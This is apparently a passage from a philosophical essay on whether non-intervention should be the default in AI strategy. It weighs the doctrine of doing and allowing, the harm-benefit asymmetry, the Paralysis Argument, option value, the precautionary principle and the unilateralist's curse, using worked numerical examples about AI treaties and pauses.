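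Hosein has the stronger argument. A police officer driving to save five people may not run over a pedestrian, and neither may anyone else. Another critique of Sunstein and Vermeule, *Killing in Good Conscience*, warns that their logic would justify many other injustices by the state. If a government saw no difference between doing harm and allowing it, it might imprison or kill innocent AI researchers whenever it expected this to save more lives. The doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it gives the government a strong reason to use other methods.

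But this does not justify a government's choosing by default not to intervene in the AI race. Hosein says that a state's failure to help can be wrong, and denies only that it is as bad as doing equal harm. He also says that a person shares responsibility for a crime if he encourages it or deliberately supplies the means, as the Sudanese government did when it armed the Janjaweed militia for its raids in Darfur. A government that pays for AI development does not intend a massacre, but it is far more involved than one that merely fails to stop companies from developing AI.

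Sunstein and Vermeule also have an argument that works even if the doctrine applies to governments. Most philosophers who think it wrong to kill for the sake of good consequences make an exception when enough lives are at stake, and Sunstein and Vermeule think that saving 18 lives for each one taken is close to the point where many would make that exception. In a world of 8.2 billion people, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. A defender of the doctrine may deny that a small chance of saving everyone is equivalent to saving 82 million people for certain. She would also have to count the people who would die during a pause. But unless she thinks that no number of lives could ever justify doing harm, she needs to estimate how many lives a treaty would save and how many would be lost before she can rule it out.

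### Counting the doctrine twice

Even if the doctrine is true and applies to every planner, there is a problem with using it to defend the default. In the four-view example, the constraint view gave the treaty a score of +20. Suppose that the treaty would prevent 40 units of harm and do 10 units of harm to other people, and that on the constraint view harm done counts twice as much as harm prevented. The score is then

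40 − (2 × 10) = +20.

If harm done and harm prevented counted equally, the treaty would score +30, so the doctrine has already lowered its score by 10 points. If the planner also makes non-intervention the default because doing harm is worse than allowing it, she counts the same consideration twice.

A stronger version of the doctrine would block the treaty without relying on the default. With a weight of *w*, the treaty scores 40 − 10*w*, which is zero when *w* is 4. With a weight of 5 it scores −10, which is enough to block it under the robustness requirement. With a weight below 4, even someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it should prefer the treaty to the race.

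The sum changes if the planner is a developer. Suppose her company would cause 10 of the 40 units of harm that the treaty prevents. Those 10 units also count double, because the treaty would stop her from causing them. The treaty's score becomes 30 + (2 × 10) − (2 × 10), or +30. Raising the weight doesn't change the score, because the two weighted terms cancel. The doctrine therefore gives such a developer no reason to prefer the race, however strongly she believes in it.

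The default also imposes the doctrine on the other three views. The existing-people view scores the treaty only 5 points below the race, because people would die waiting for medicine, and it need not distinguish killing from letting die. The constraint view, the only one that includes the doctrine, scores the treaty 20 points above the race. Yet the foundation rejects the treaty, supposedly out of respect for the doctrine. It would do so whether it thought the doctrine 90% or only 5% likely to be true, because the robustness requirement doesn't use probabilities.

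The robustness requirement needs only a ranking of the options. A believer in the doctrine can provide one by considering everything that matters about the treaty, including whom it harms and how, and then judging whether it is better or worse than letting the race continue. Her ranking will reflect the doctrine even if, as some philosophers would object, a moral rule can't be reduced to a number. Shelly Kagan, for example, doubts that we can find an act's moral status by adding up the separate effects of each relevant factor, but the believer can rank the two options without adding anything up.

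Kamm's trolley case does not help the defender either. The bystander leaves the trolley alone because the harms are equal and causing harm is worse than allowing it. Disagreement between moral views about a treaty does not mean that the options are equally harmful.

The defender's best answer is that the default protects people from having their moral disagreement overridden, which is a wrong of its own that no view's score includes. A planner who pushes through a treaty forces it on people who reasonably reject her moral outlook, such as a sick person who would rather take his chances with AI. If she abstains, she forces nothing on him. On this account, the default responds only to that wrong and does not count the treaty's other harms a second time. The answer fits Quinn's idea that people should have a say over what others do to them, and it would have some force for a private foundation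 that had no part in the race.

This reply is much less convincing for developers, who impose risks on people who reasonably reject the developers' moral outlook. It is also weak for governments, because a government that permits the AI race also forbids its citizens to stop AI companies by force, and so imposes on people who don't want to face the danger. Hosein thinks governments may fairly restrict self-defence because consistent enforcement of the law makes everyone safer. That justification is harder to accept when a government leaves its citizens exposed to the danger and prevents them from dealing with it themselves.

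The answer also fits the robustness requirement badly, because it is about respect for people, while the requirement lets any plausible moral view rule out a strategy. A planner who wanted to avoid overriding people would ask how many object to the treaty, how many object to the race, and how badly each option would treat them. Under the robustness requirement, a plausible view can rule out the treaty even if nobody alive holds it, but the race isn't ruled out even if billions of people object to it.

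## The reply that harms count for more than benefits

The doctrine of doing and allowing compares the harm a person does with the harm she allows. An AI treaty would also benefit people, and the doctrine does not settle how much benefit would make up for the harm. A defender of the robustness requirement can address that question with the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit.

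MacAskill and Mogensen accept an argument by Shelly Kagan that the doctrine needs this principle. In Rescue, the driver can save five people from the tide only by running over someone on the path. The doctrine can explain why killing one person is worse than letting five drown. But if she drives on, she also saves five people, and saving them is something she does too. To explain why she must stop, we also have to hold that the harm of killing one person counts for more than the benefit of saving five.

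### Acts and outcomes

This principle differs from the belief that suffering matters more than happiness, though the two are easy to confuse. That belief is about outcomes, and it applies in the same way whoever causes the suffering. Suppose the AI race would lead to 50 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and a treaty to 25 of happiness and 20 of suffering. With equal weights, the race is better, by 10 to 5. If suffering counts double, the race scores −30 and the treaty −15, so the treaty is better. With some other forecasts, the extra weight on suffering would favour the race, so it does not favour inaction as such.

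The harm-benefit asymmetry biases AI strategy toward inaction because it gives extra weight only to harm that the planner herself does. If her treaty ruins people, their losses count twice as much as they would if she stood aside and a company ruined the same number of people.

A supporter of the treaty might answer that reducing AI risk prevents harm, so it should get the greater weight too. Whether reducing risk looks like preventing a harm or conferring a benefit depends on the baseline. Unruh distinguishes two kinds of account of harm. The first compares a person's condition with how she was before, and the second compares it with how she would otherwise have been. Unruh finds the first kind more plausible, although the second is better known.

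Suppose AI would kill a healthy woman if the race continued. Compared with the present, a treaty protects her from a loss, but compared with a continued race, it gives her extra years of life, which looks like a gain. For a sick man whom AI would cure, the treaty takes away his cure compared with a continued race, but only withholds an improvement compared with the present.

If the treaty leaves her 40 better off and him 30 worse off, and losses count double, it scores 40 − (2 × 30) = −20 measured from the default course and (2 × 40) − 30 = +50 measured from the present state. Anyone who gives losses more weight than gains can therefore support or oppose the treaty by choosing a baseline.

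As Kagan uses the harm-benefit asymmetry, preventing harm that nature or somebody else would cause counts as a benefit and gets no extra weight. For example, he counts saving the five people in Rescue from drowning as a benefit. The treaty's supporter therefore can't give risk reduction extra weight by describing it as harm prevention. It matters much more whether the treaty harms the sick man or merely allows his illness to continue. Only a developer who cancels her own dangerous project can claim the extra weight for reducing risk.

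### How sure a planner has to be

The asymmetry also affects decisions where nobody knows whether an intervention will help. Suppose an act does one unit of good with probability *q*, and otherwise does one unit of harm, which counts *k* times as much. Its expected value is *q* − *k*(1 − *q*), which is above zero only if

*q* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

If harms and benefits count equally, the act needs only a better-than-even chance of doing good. If harms count double, it needs a chance above 2/3. If they count ten times as much, as Saunders suggested for people who impose serious risks on others, it needs a chance above about 91%.

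This creates a range of probabilities in which the planner is not allowed to act in either direction. Suppose that slowing AI does good exactly when speeding it up would do harm, and vice versa. A planner who counts harms double and thinks there is a 60% chance that slowing AI would help cannot slow it down, because 60% is below 2/3. She cannot speed it up either, because that has only a 40% chance of helping. She has to do neither whenever the probability that slowing AI would help is between 1/3 and 2/3. If she counts harms ten times as much as benefits, that range widens to between about 9% and 91%.

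So the asymmetry does favour inaction, even for a planner with a single moral view and no attachment to the status quo. But it is much less strict than the robustness requirement, because it requires good odds before intervening rather than agreement among all moral views. If new evidence raises her estimate from 60% to 70%, she may act. If the possible good is ten times as large as the possible harm, and harms count double, she needs only a chance above 1/6.

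### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think the asymmetry has a much stranger consequence when combined with the doctrine of doing and allowing. Their Paralysis Argument starts with effects nobody can foresee. A woman drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so her trip may cause a different person to be born. Everything that person does will then be partly a result of the trip. That person will delay others too, and the changes will multiply from one generation to the next.

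Some of these effects will be deaths. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Each new motorist therefore has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident. Over the centuries, the trip for milk may lead to hundreds, thousands or even millions of deaths. It will probably also prevent about as many, because the people who would have been born instead would have had accidents too.

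In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves argues that simple unforeseeable effects are not a serious problem, because we can reasonably treat them as equally likely to be good or bad. Someone who counts harms and benefits equally can then ignore these effects, because they cancel out. But if harms count for more than benefits, a thousand deaths outweigh a thousand rescues.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with the Dice of Fortuna. A sealed box holds two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. If you shake the box and roll less than the average, you save a life. If you roll the average or more, you kill someone. Either way you gain a dollar. They think anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm should refuse to shake the box, since a chance of saving one person does not make up for a similar chance of killing another. The threshold also rules out shaking the box, because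 the chance of doing good is around a half and the required chance is 2/3. Driving to the supermarket is like shaking the box many times, except that you gain milk instead of a dollar.

The alternative is to sit still at home. Different people will then be born and have accidents, but MacAskill and Mogensen think that someone who sits still only allows those deaths. Suppose that going out and staying in each lead to 1,000 unforeseeable deaths and 1,000 unforeseeable rescues, and that a death one causes counts double. Staying in scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Going out scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of buying milk is too small to make up the difference. Saving a child's life on the way wouldn't make up the difference either, because the child and her descendants will have unforeseeable effects of their own.

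This calculation gives no extra weight to benefits you bring about yourself. A case called Medicine supports that assumption. You have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should obviously let the other person save the five. If doing good outweighed allowing good by as much as doing harm outweighs allowing harm, you would have to save the one.

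Supposing that human lives do far more good than harm hardly affects the comparison with staying in. Southan's *Summary*, written for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, does list the assumption that they don't. But if there were 3,000 rescues for every 1,000 deaths, going out would score 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000, and staying in would score 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000. Staying in would still be better by 1,000, because the rescues would happen either way.

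The argument implies that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen call this conclusion absurd and use it as evidence against the principles that lead to it. They mention the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*, in which a devout person sits motionless until she starves, so that she harms no living thing. Retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah would not be enough, since one would have to travel there and stock it. They admit that sitting still does not always count as merely allowing harm, as the Earthquake case shows, but they expect any alternative their argument required to be almost as unattractive.

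Nye's *Chaos and Constraints* (2014) had already reached a similar result from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny changes can have huge effects. Even a hermit who does nothing but tend his garden will probably set off some distant disaster and prevent another. Nye concludes that people who accept special constraints on doing harm must either let themselves waste away or kill themselves. He thinks we should give up the constraints instead.

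The argument is awkward for anyone who uses the asymmetry to defend leaving the AI race alone. A foundation that decides against backing a treaty still acts, since its staff drive home and it spends the money on something else. If unforeseeable harms count double, they count against those acts as well as against the treaty. The asymmetry would then support doing almost nothing at all, which is not the baseline planners have in mind.

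### Leaving out remote effects

The simplest reply is that unforeseeable effects don't matter morally. The philosopher James Lenman holds roughly this view. He thinks we should ordinarily not concern ourselves with effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee, and that we should try to live with dignity and mutual respect rather than promote distant results we cannot predict.

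MacAskill and Mogensen reply that Lenman has no sensible way to separate foreseeable from unforeseeable effects. If an effect counted as foreseeable only when we knew it would happen, we would be free to endanger people recklessly. If it counted only above some fixed probability, we would get the wrong answer in a case they call Button. You are about to press a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. Then you learn that, with the same probability, it would kill a million people instead. You should think again, so the size of a possible harm has to matter as well as its probability. The Paralysis Argument already takes both into account.

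Unruh adds that the harms in the Paralysis Argument are foreseeable in one sense, because the driver can know that she will almost certainly harm somebody, even though she cannot know whom or when. If you pour an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will turn poisonous one day, not knowing the details doesn't excuse you. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Lenman's paper of the same name, similarly holds that invisible consequences still matter in principle.

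Perhaps it matters instead how a harm comes about. A trip for milk leads to deaths only through a very long chain of events, which includes many other people's choices. But the Arms Trader case suggests that someone else's choice does not remove one's own responsibility, and MacAskill and Mogensen give another case to suggest that a long chain does not either. An illusionist invites you to press a button on a box full of millions of mechanisms. Nobody knows how they work, but he tells you that when they stop, a person in the front row will be dead. If you press the button, you kill that person, however complicated the machinery is.

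Nye shows what would follow if long causal chains did excuse us. A driver can reach five drowning people by either of two roads. On the first, her car will press down a platform and crush one person. On the second, it will set off hundreds of mechanisms that eventually crush four. A constraint that applied only to direct harm would lead her to take the second road and kill four people instead of one.

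On some accounts of harm, the trip does not harm people who would never have existed without it. But MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the trip owed their existence to it. Until then, people who exist because of the trip would keep causing accidents that injure others who would have existed anyway.

### What everyone can expect beforehand

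A more promising reply is that the trip for milk is a reasonable risk from everybody's point of view. The trip is as likely to help any given person as to harm them, and the driver also gets milk. So, judged beforehand, it improves the driver's prospects without worsening anyone else's. On this reply, people cannot reasonably object to such an act, even though it will harm some of them.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer with Kamm's ambulance case, in which they think it would be wrong for a town to use an ambulance even though it makes every resident safer. Readers who would accept the ambulance will not find this convincing.

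Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, raises an objection that applies even to people who count harms for more than benefits. A runaway trolley is heading for two suitcases, and a third stands on a bridge above the track. Each suitcase has one person inside, but nobody knows who is in which. Pushing the third suitcase off the bridge would stop the trolley. This would reduce each person's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3, so pushing is in everyone's interest. If everyone knew who was on the bridge, pushing would no longer be in that person's interest, and most people who accept constraints on doing harm would say that you must not push.

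Now suppose you have to start pushing a rusty lever at noon and keep pushing until a quarter past one, but at one o'clock everyone finds out who is where. You start at noon because pushing is in everyone's interest, and you stop at one o'clock because it no longer is. The two people on the track die, just as they would have if you had done nothing, and you have traumatised the person on the bridge for no reason. You could avoid this by not starting when you predict that you would stop. Kowalczyk shows that this more careful policy goes wrong in another case, where you can either push at once and traumatise the survivors, or wait an hour and push without traumatising anyone. Since you know you would refuse to push after the hour, you push now and cause the trauma. He concludes that we have to either keep the constraints even when breaking them is in everyone's interest, or drop them, and he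 prefers to drop them.

His objection is weak in the supermarket case, because nobody will find out whom the trip will kill before it is too late to cancel. It matters more for AI policy. A government might begin a ten-year pause when nobody knows who will lose by it, then abandon it after five years when particular patients can show that they are dying for lack of a cure. If the safety benefits depended on completing the pause, people would have suffered half its harms and gained little or nothing.

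The reply would seldom help a treaty anyway, because it requires that nobody's prospects get worse. This is another unanimity requirement, applied to people instead of moral views. Any delay may well worsen the prospects of an 85-year-old man with heart disease, so the treaty would fail the requirement.

### Risks that nobody adds to

Unruh has a better version of this reply. She thinks the reason against doing harm is much weaker when an act does not increase anyone's risk of suffering that harm. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall soon, she endangers the drivers below. But if a rock is already there and she replaces it with an identical one, the new rock will fall at a different moment and hit a different driver. She will have harmed that driver without increasing any driver's risk.

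Everyday acts are like replacing the rock. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent any given harm in the distant future as to cause it. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh states more precisely that when behaviour doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this principle, the driver may go out for milk, because the 1,000 deaths that follow from going out count the same as the 1,000 that follow from staying in.

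The driver still knows that she will almost certainly have caused somebody's death. Unruh replies with the example of an officer running a vaccination campaign. Two stores hold the same vaccine, each with the same share of contaminated vials, and there is no time to test them. The officer uses the second store because it involves less paperwork. Different people will fall ill than if she had used the first, but her choice seems permissible. Unruh thinks knowing that a choice will almost certainly harm somebody may give victims a claim to compensation and the officer a reason to take precautions, without making the choice wrong.

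Her principle also explains what is wrong with Kamm's ambulance, which increases each resident's risk of being run over by an ambulance but offers better access to hospital in return. These are different things, and Unruh thinks the better access does not cancel the added risk. A company whose product caused one cancer and prevented an equal amount of another would still be doing harm. But the town could buy an extra ordinary ambulance if it also trained its drivers well enough that the risk of ambulance accidents did not rise.

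Suppose a treaty would reduce everyone's risk of being killed by AI by 1 percentage point but increase everyone's risk of dying of illness by 0.6 points. Everyone would be safer overall, so the argument from expected benefit to all would lift the constraint. On Unruh's principle, the extra deaths from illness are a separate harm. If the treaty does that harm and harms count double, the 0.6 points count as 1.2 and outweigh the benefit. If the increase were only 0.4 points, it would count as 0.8 and the benefit would outweigh it.

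Unruh's reply creates a problem in an AI race. In Arms Trader, the dictator will get his weapons whether or not you sell them to him, so your sale does not increase his victims' risk, and her principle seems to make it much easier to justify. A developer with close rivals could use the same excuse. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which someone else will shoot the victim if you don't. She suggests that we condemn the shooting partly because we can never rule out that the victim would have escaped. This is a good answer to most developers, since an additional competitor will usually bring a dangerous launch forward or put pressure on the others to take less care. But if a developer added nothing to anyone's risk, we would need another reason to condemn her, such as the wrong of taking part.

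### Intended harms and vivid ones

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that special constraints should apply only to harms a person intends or uses as a means. This is a version of the doctrine of double effect. The driver does not intend anyone's death when she goes out for milk, so the constraints would not apply to her. Merely foreseen harms would still count, but with no extra weight.

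But this version would allow the driver in Rescue to carry on, because she does not need the person on the path to die. Chappell expects most people who accept constraints to want something stronger for that reason. An example from Nye makes the restriction to intended harms look worse. You can save five patients by taking the organs of one healthy person, or by driving over four people trapped on the road to the medicine. If only intended harms were special, you would have to kill the four merely to avoid intending harm to one.

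Chappell suspects that our intuitions about harm mostly depend on how vivid the victim is. We can picture the person on the path, but not somebody who dies in an accident three centuries from now. He suggests that if vividness is a poor reason for counting some harms more than others, constraints against vivid harms may be no better founded than constraints against remote ones. He gives no evidence for this suspicion. Unruh's principle is a competing explanation, because the driver in Rescue greatly increases the risk to the person on the path, while the shopper doesn't increase the risk to anyone in the distant future.

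The suspicion is still useful to a planner. The people a treaty would hurt include patients and employees who can describe their losses on television, while most of the people it might save would never know it had saved them. If harms seem to count for more than benefits in a debate about a treaty, this may be part of the reason.

### Acting for the long run

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. They have argued that no short-term benefit can make up for the unforeseeable harm an act does over the centuries. But some acts are meant to improve those centuries, and their intended benefits are on the same scale as the harms. They give the examples of reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic and limiting climate change, and they quote Bostrom's calculation that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

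Ordinary charity would not be enough. Nye considers a person who earns as much as possible and gives it to charities such as Oxfam. She might save hundreds or thousands of people, but he expects the unpredictable effects of such a life to kill far more. Under MacAskill and Mogensen's proposed way out, a diplomat could therefore negotiate an AI treaty but could not take a holiday unless it helped her negotiate. They accept that this is extraordinarily demanding, but reply that consequentialism is just as demanding, so people who believe in constraints can no longer object that consequentialism demands too much.

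For AI strategy, this means the asymmetry supports the opposite conclusion from the one defenders of the robustness requirement wanted. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI would be one of the few things a planner was allowed to do, and ignoring the AI race and carrying on with ordinary business would be forbidden. But an intervention is allowed only if it improves the long-run future in expectation, and by enough. Suppose a treaty has a probability *q* of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and otherwise raises it by one point. If harms count double, *q* has to exceed 2/3. The size of the future doesn't change this threshold, because the same number of future lives is at stake either way. The threshold falls toward a half if we think that nobody harms future people by preventing their existence, since the lost future is then only a lost benefit.

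Counting harms for more also raises a problem if the treaty succeeds. By the reasoning of the Paralysis Argument, someone who saves humanity is partly responsible for everything that happens afterwards, including every war and cruelty. If harms count double, saving humanity is justified only if the future holds more than twice as much good as harm. It may well do so, but that depends on what the future is like, not just on how long it lasts. A planner who expected AI to cause enormous suffering might have to conclude that saving humanity would be wrong.

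### How much of the asymmetry survives

MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that people who reject consequentialism must either accept a very demanding morality or revise the asymmetries. Unruh's reply shows that a modest revision is enough: we can keep the extra weight for harms that an act makes more likely for somebody, and drop it for effects that merely change who suffers. This revision still condemns the driver in Rescue, but it permits ordinary life. It has a drawback, as Arms Trader shows, but a much smaller one than having to sit still until we starve. The Paralysis Argument therefore refutes the asymmetry as a general default that counts against everything a person does, but not the narrower principle that we need a specially good reason to put people in greater danger.

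The narrower principle counts against an intervention only when the intervention increases someone's risk, so it cannot justify exempting inaction from the robustness test. Interventions differ greatly in how much they increase risk. Publishing safety test results rarely increases anyone's risk by much, while a treaty that delays medicine may increase the risk to many sick people.

The principle also applies to the companies in the race. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a developer's project raises everyone's risk of being killed by AI by 1 point and lowers their risk of dying of illness by 0.6 points. If harms count double, the project scores 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. The treaty that stops the project scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 if withholding the medicine counts as doing harm, and +0.4 if it does not. A planner outside the race who accepts the principle may therefore have a slight reason not to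 impose the treaty, while the developer has a reason seven times as strong to stop.

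## The reply that caution and existing value justify a default

A planner who gives up every special rule about doing harm can still want a default, because she may fear irreversible mistakes or want to protect things that are already good. In an AI race, these concerns could lead her to protect the present state or to leave the default course alone. She can't do both for long, because the race will change the present state if it is left alone.

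### Waiting for information

Economists have a precise argument for delaying irreversible decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could become farmland. If the owner clears the forest now, she can't get it back, but if she waits, she can still clear it later. Waiting is useful if she doesn't know how valuable the forest is and expects to find out. The quasi-option value is how much better waiting is, on average, than committing now to the better of two options, clearing the forest or preserving it forever. It can be positive even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

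Suppose a company could release a powerful AI system that nobody could later withdraw. There is a 70% chance that the system is safe and would do 100 units of good, and a 30% chance that it is dangerous and would do 200 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of

(0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 200) = +10.

Never releasing it is worth 0, so if the company had to commit itself today, it should release. But suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe, and would cut the benefit of a safe system to 90. The company would cancel a dangerous system, so waiting is worth

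(0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 0) = +63.

The quasi-option value is 63 − 10 = 53. If the tests taught the company nothing, releasing the system a year late would be worth only 63 − 60 = 3, and the company would do better to release it at once.

This is a good argument for delaying the release, but a planner who leaves the race alone does not delay it. If competition leads the company to release today, not intervening is worth 10. A treaty that enforced the year of testing would be worth 63 minus any losses from the treaty, so it would be better than not intervening if those losses were below 53.

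One company can't keep the option open by itself. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally risky system during the year, waiting is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 63) = 20.6, so the company gains about 11 instead of 53 by waiting.

A treaty can be irreversible too. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on preventing warming, but may not be able to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. Suppose the treaty might become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of the system. With the numbers above and no other harms, the treaty is still better than an immediate release unless the chance of permanence is above 84%. If a permanent treaty also brought oppression, that threshold would be lower.

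These numbers are invented, and real option values may be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### Learning by waiting and by building

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the original argument for postponing development assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. AI research doesn't fit that assumption, because a halt could stop some of the learning that was supposed to justify the halt.

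In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) considers a hunter who can either cross grass that may hide a snake or make a long detour. He learns how common snakes are only by crossing. De Lara proves that the hunter's best strategy is to cross until bad experiences make the detour look better, and then to make the detour forever. If he is pessimistic enough at the start, he never crosses. Once he avoids the grass, he learns nothing that could change his mind. An observer might accuse him of status quo bias, although his reasoning is perfect. A complete ban on AI research could also last indefinitely, because it would prevent the research that might justify lifting it. But De Lara's snakes are not deadly, and learning by crossing would be far less attractive if one bite could kill everyone.

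Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company scales up a technology over time and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm than society does. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level she would choose herself given what she knows, and she revises the cap as she learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it's because it values the chance to stop later, and society benefits from that chance too.

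Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports a binding limit that rises or stays the same depending on the evidence, not an indefinite halt or an unrestricted race. The limit might be loose. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That is evidence against a pause in 2023, but on their account the right limit changes with what people learn.

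Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having an AI model in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model. A pause in development prevents only the danger of advancing. If a company develops the same models more slowly, people spend longer exposed to each one. Delay therefore reduces the total danger only if people use the time well, chiefly for safety research.

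Gan works through a plan in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the path it would have followed anyway. In his scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts down the original path a year late can follow it with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

Gan asks how productive safety research must be, at minimum, for this plan to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. With research that productive, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in his full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates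 of the real risk. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if it is much less productive than he supposes, no plan can meet both limits.

### Transition costs and downside risk

Some changes are not worth the trouble. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road. The genie would reverse the signs by magic, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left merely because it is the status quo. The trouble of switching normally justifies keeping left.

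A planner can ask whether she would accept a treaty if it could be signed and enforced overnight. If she would, she objects only to the burden of getting there, which she can estimate. Bostrom and Ord point out, in discussing human enhancement, that the burden of a transition comes once while the benefits can be permanent. A treaty that imposes a burden of 30 units to set up and does 4 units of good a year breaks even after seven and a half years. If superintelligence makes the treaty irrelevant after five years, it will have done only 20 units of good, too little to justify setting it up. But a treaty might do most of its good at the end of that period, by preventing a disastrous launch.

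The race has transition costs too. Bostrom and Ord mention that people might have to rewrite school curricula and tax codes if human intelligence rose. Rapid progress in AI could require many more such changes. A planner who dislikes upheaval therefore has a reason to slow the race, but she must weigh it against the difficulty of negotiating and enforcing a treaty.

Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty about an intervention favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, since the results might also be better than anyone imagined. As in Chappell's vaccine cases, the choice should depend on the total risk. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of an AI disaster from 20% to 10%, but would create a 5% risk of an equally bad war over its enforcement. The total risk would still fall from 20% to about 15%.

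### The precautionary principle

Many environmental agreements contain some form of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this mild version favours intervention, because governments need not wait for proof that the race is dangerous. A stronger version forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. Someone who wants a default against an AI treaty needs the stronger version, since it puts the burden of proof on the treaty's supporters.

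Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. A drug regulator, for example, could neither approve a new drug nor withhold it, since either choice might lead to deaths. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

In AI strategy, the strong version of the principle forbids both the race, which might kill everyone, and a treaty, which might delay cures or start a war. A planner can get advice from the principle only by choosing one danger to apply it to, and that choice determines the advice.

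A defender of the principle can't exempt inaction from the test merely by saying that it is not an activity, because that assumes the default the principle was supposed to justify. She would also have to bring back the doctrine that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

The planner could instead apply the principle only to catastrophes. Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophic risks, as long as governments also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. With this restriction, ordinary drawbacks of a treaty, such as lost profits, no longer block it, but the risk of extinction still counts against the race. The principle again gives no guidance if a treaty might also end in catastrophe, for example by creating a permanent world dictatorship. She would then have to compare the probabilities of the two disasters.

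### When anyone can act alone

Another argument for restraint applies when many people can each take the same risk on everyone's behalf. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the whole planet. In a real case, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits before him, but one person doing so was enough to start a plague.

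To see how the curse works, suppose that an act has a true value of −1, and that each person's estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the act would do good. If *N* people can act and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.84^*N*.

The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Even if they are all unselfish and as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, the act happens too often, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

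Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own estimates suggest. They call this the principle of conformity. In one version of their model, each person in a group of two should act only if she estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if she estimates it at more than 1. The group could also vote. With five people and the same errors as before, a majority would wrongly approve the act only about 3% of the time.

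The curse applies to AI developers as well. Any one of several companies could launch a dangerous system that affected everyone, and the company most optimistic about its safety would tend to launch first. Unlike the people in the model, real developers share information and many assumptions, so their errors are not independent, which weakens the curse. But they also differ in wanting profit and prestige, so a company might launch even if it estimated that the benefit to humanity was negative. The principle of conformity therefore gives a developer a reason to hold back. In a race, she also needs an agreement with her rivals, because she has reason to fear that holding back alone will achieve nothing.

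American microbiologists made such an agreement in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they settled on guidelines for resuming the work. They had to act collectively to make not proceeding the default.

National laws are not enough to prevent the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic country can still allow what the others forbid. A vote among the companies able to build superintelligence would be unfair. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it would exclude anyone who could have developed the ability but thought the project was a bad idea, which would skew the result towards going ahead. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

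The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for a planner not to take drastic measures on her own, such as sabotaging a data centre because she alone is convinced that this would help. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that many governments negotiate, since negotiation is one way of avoiding unilateral action.

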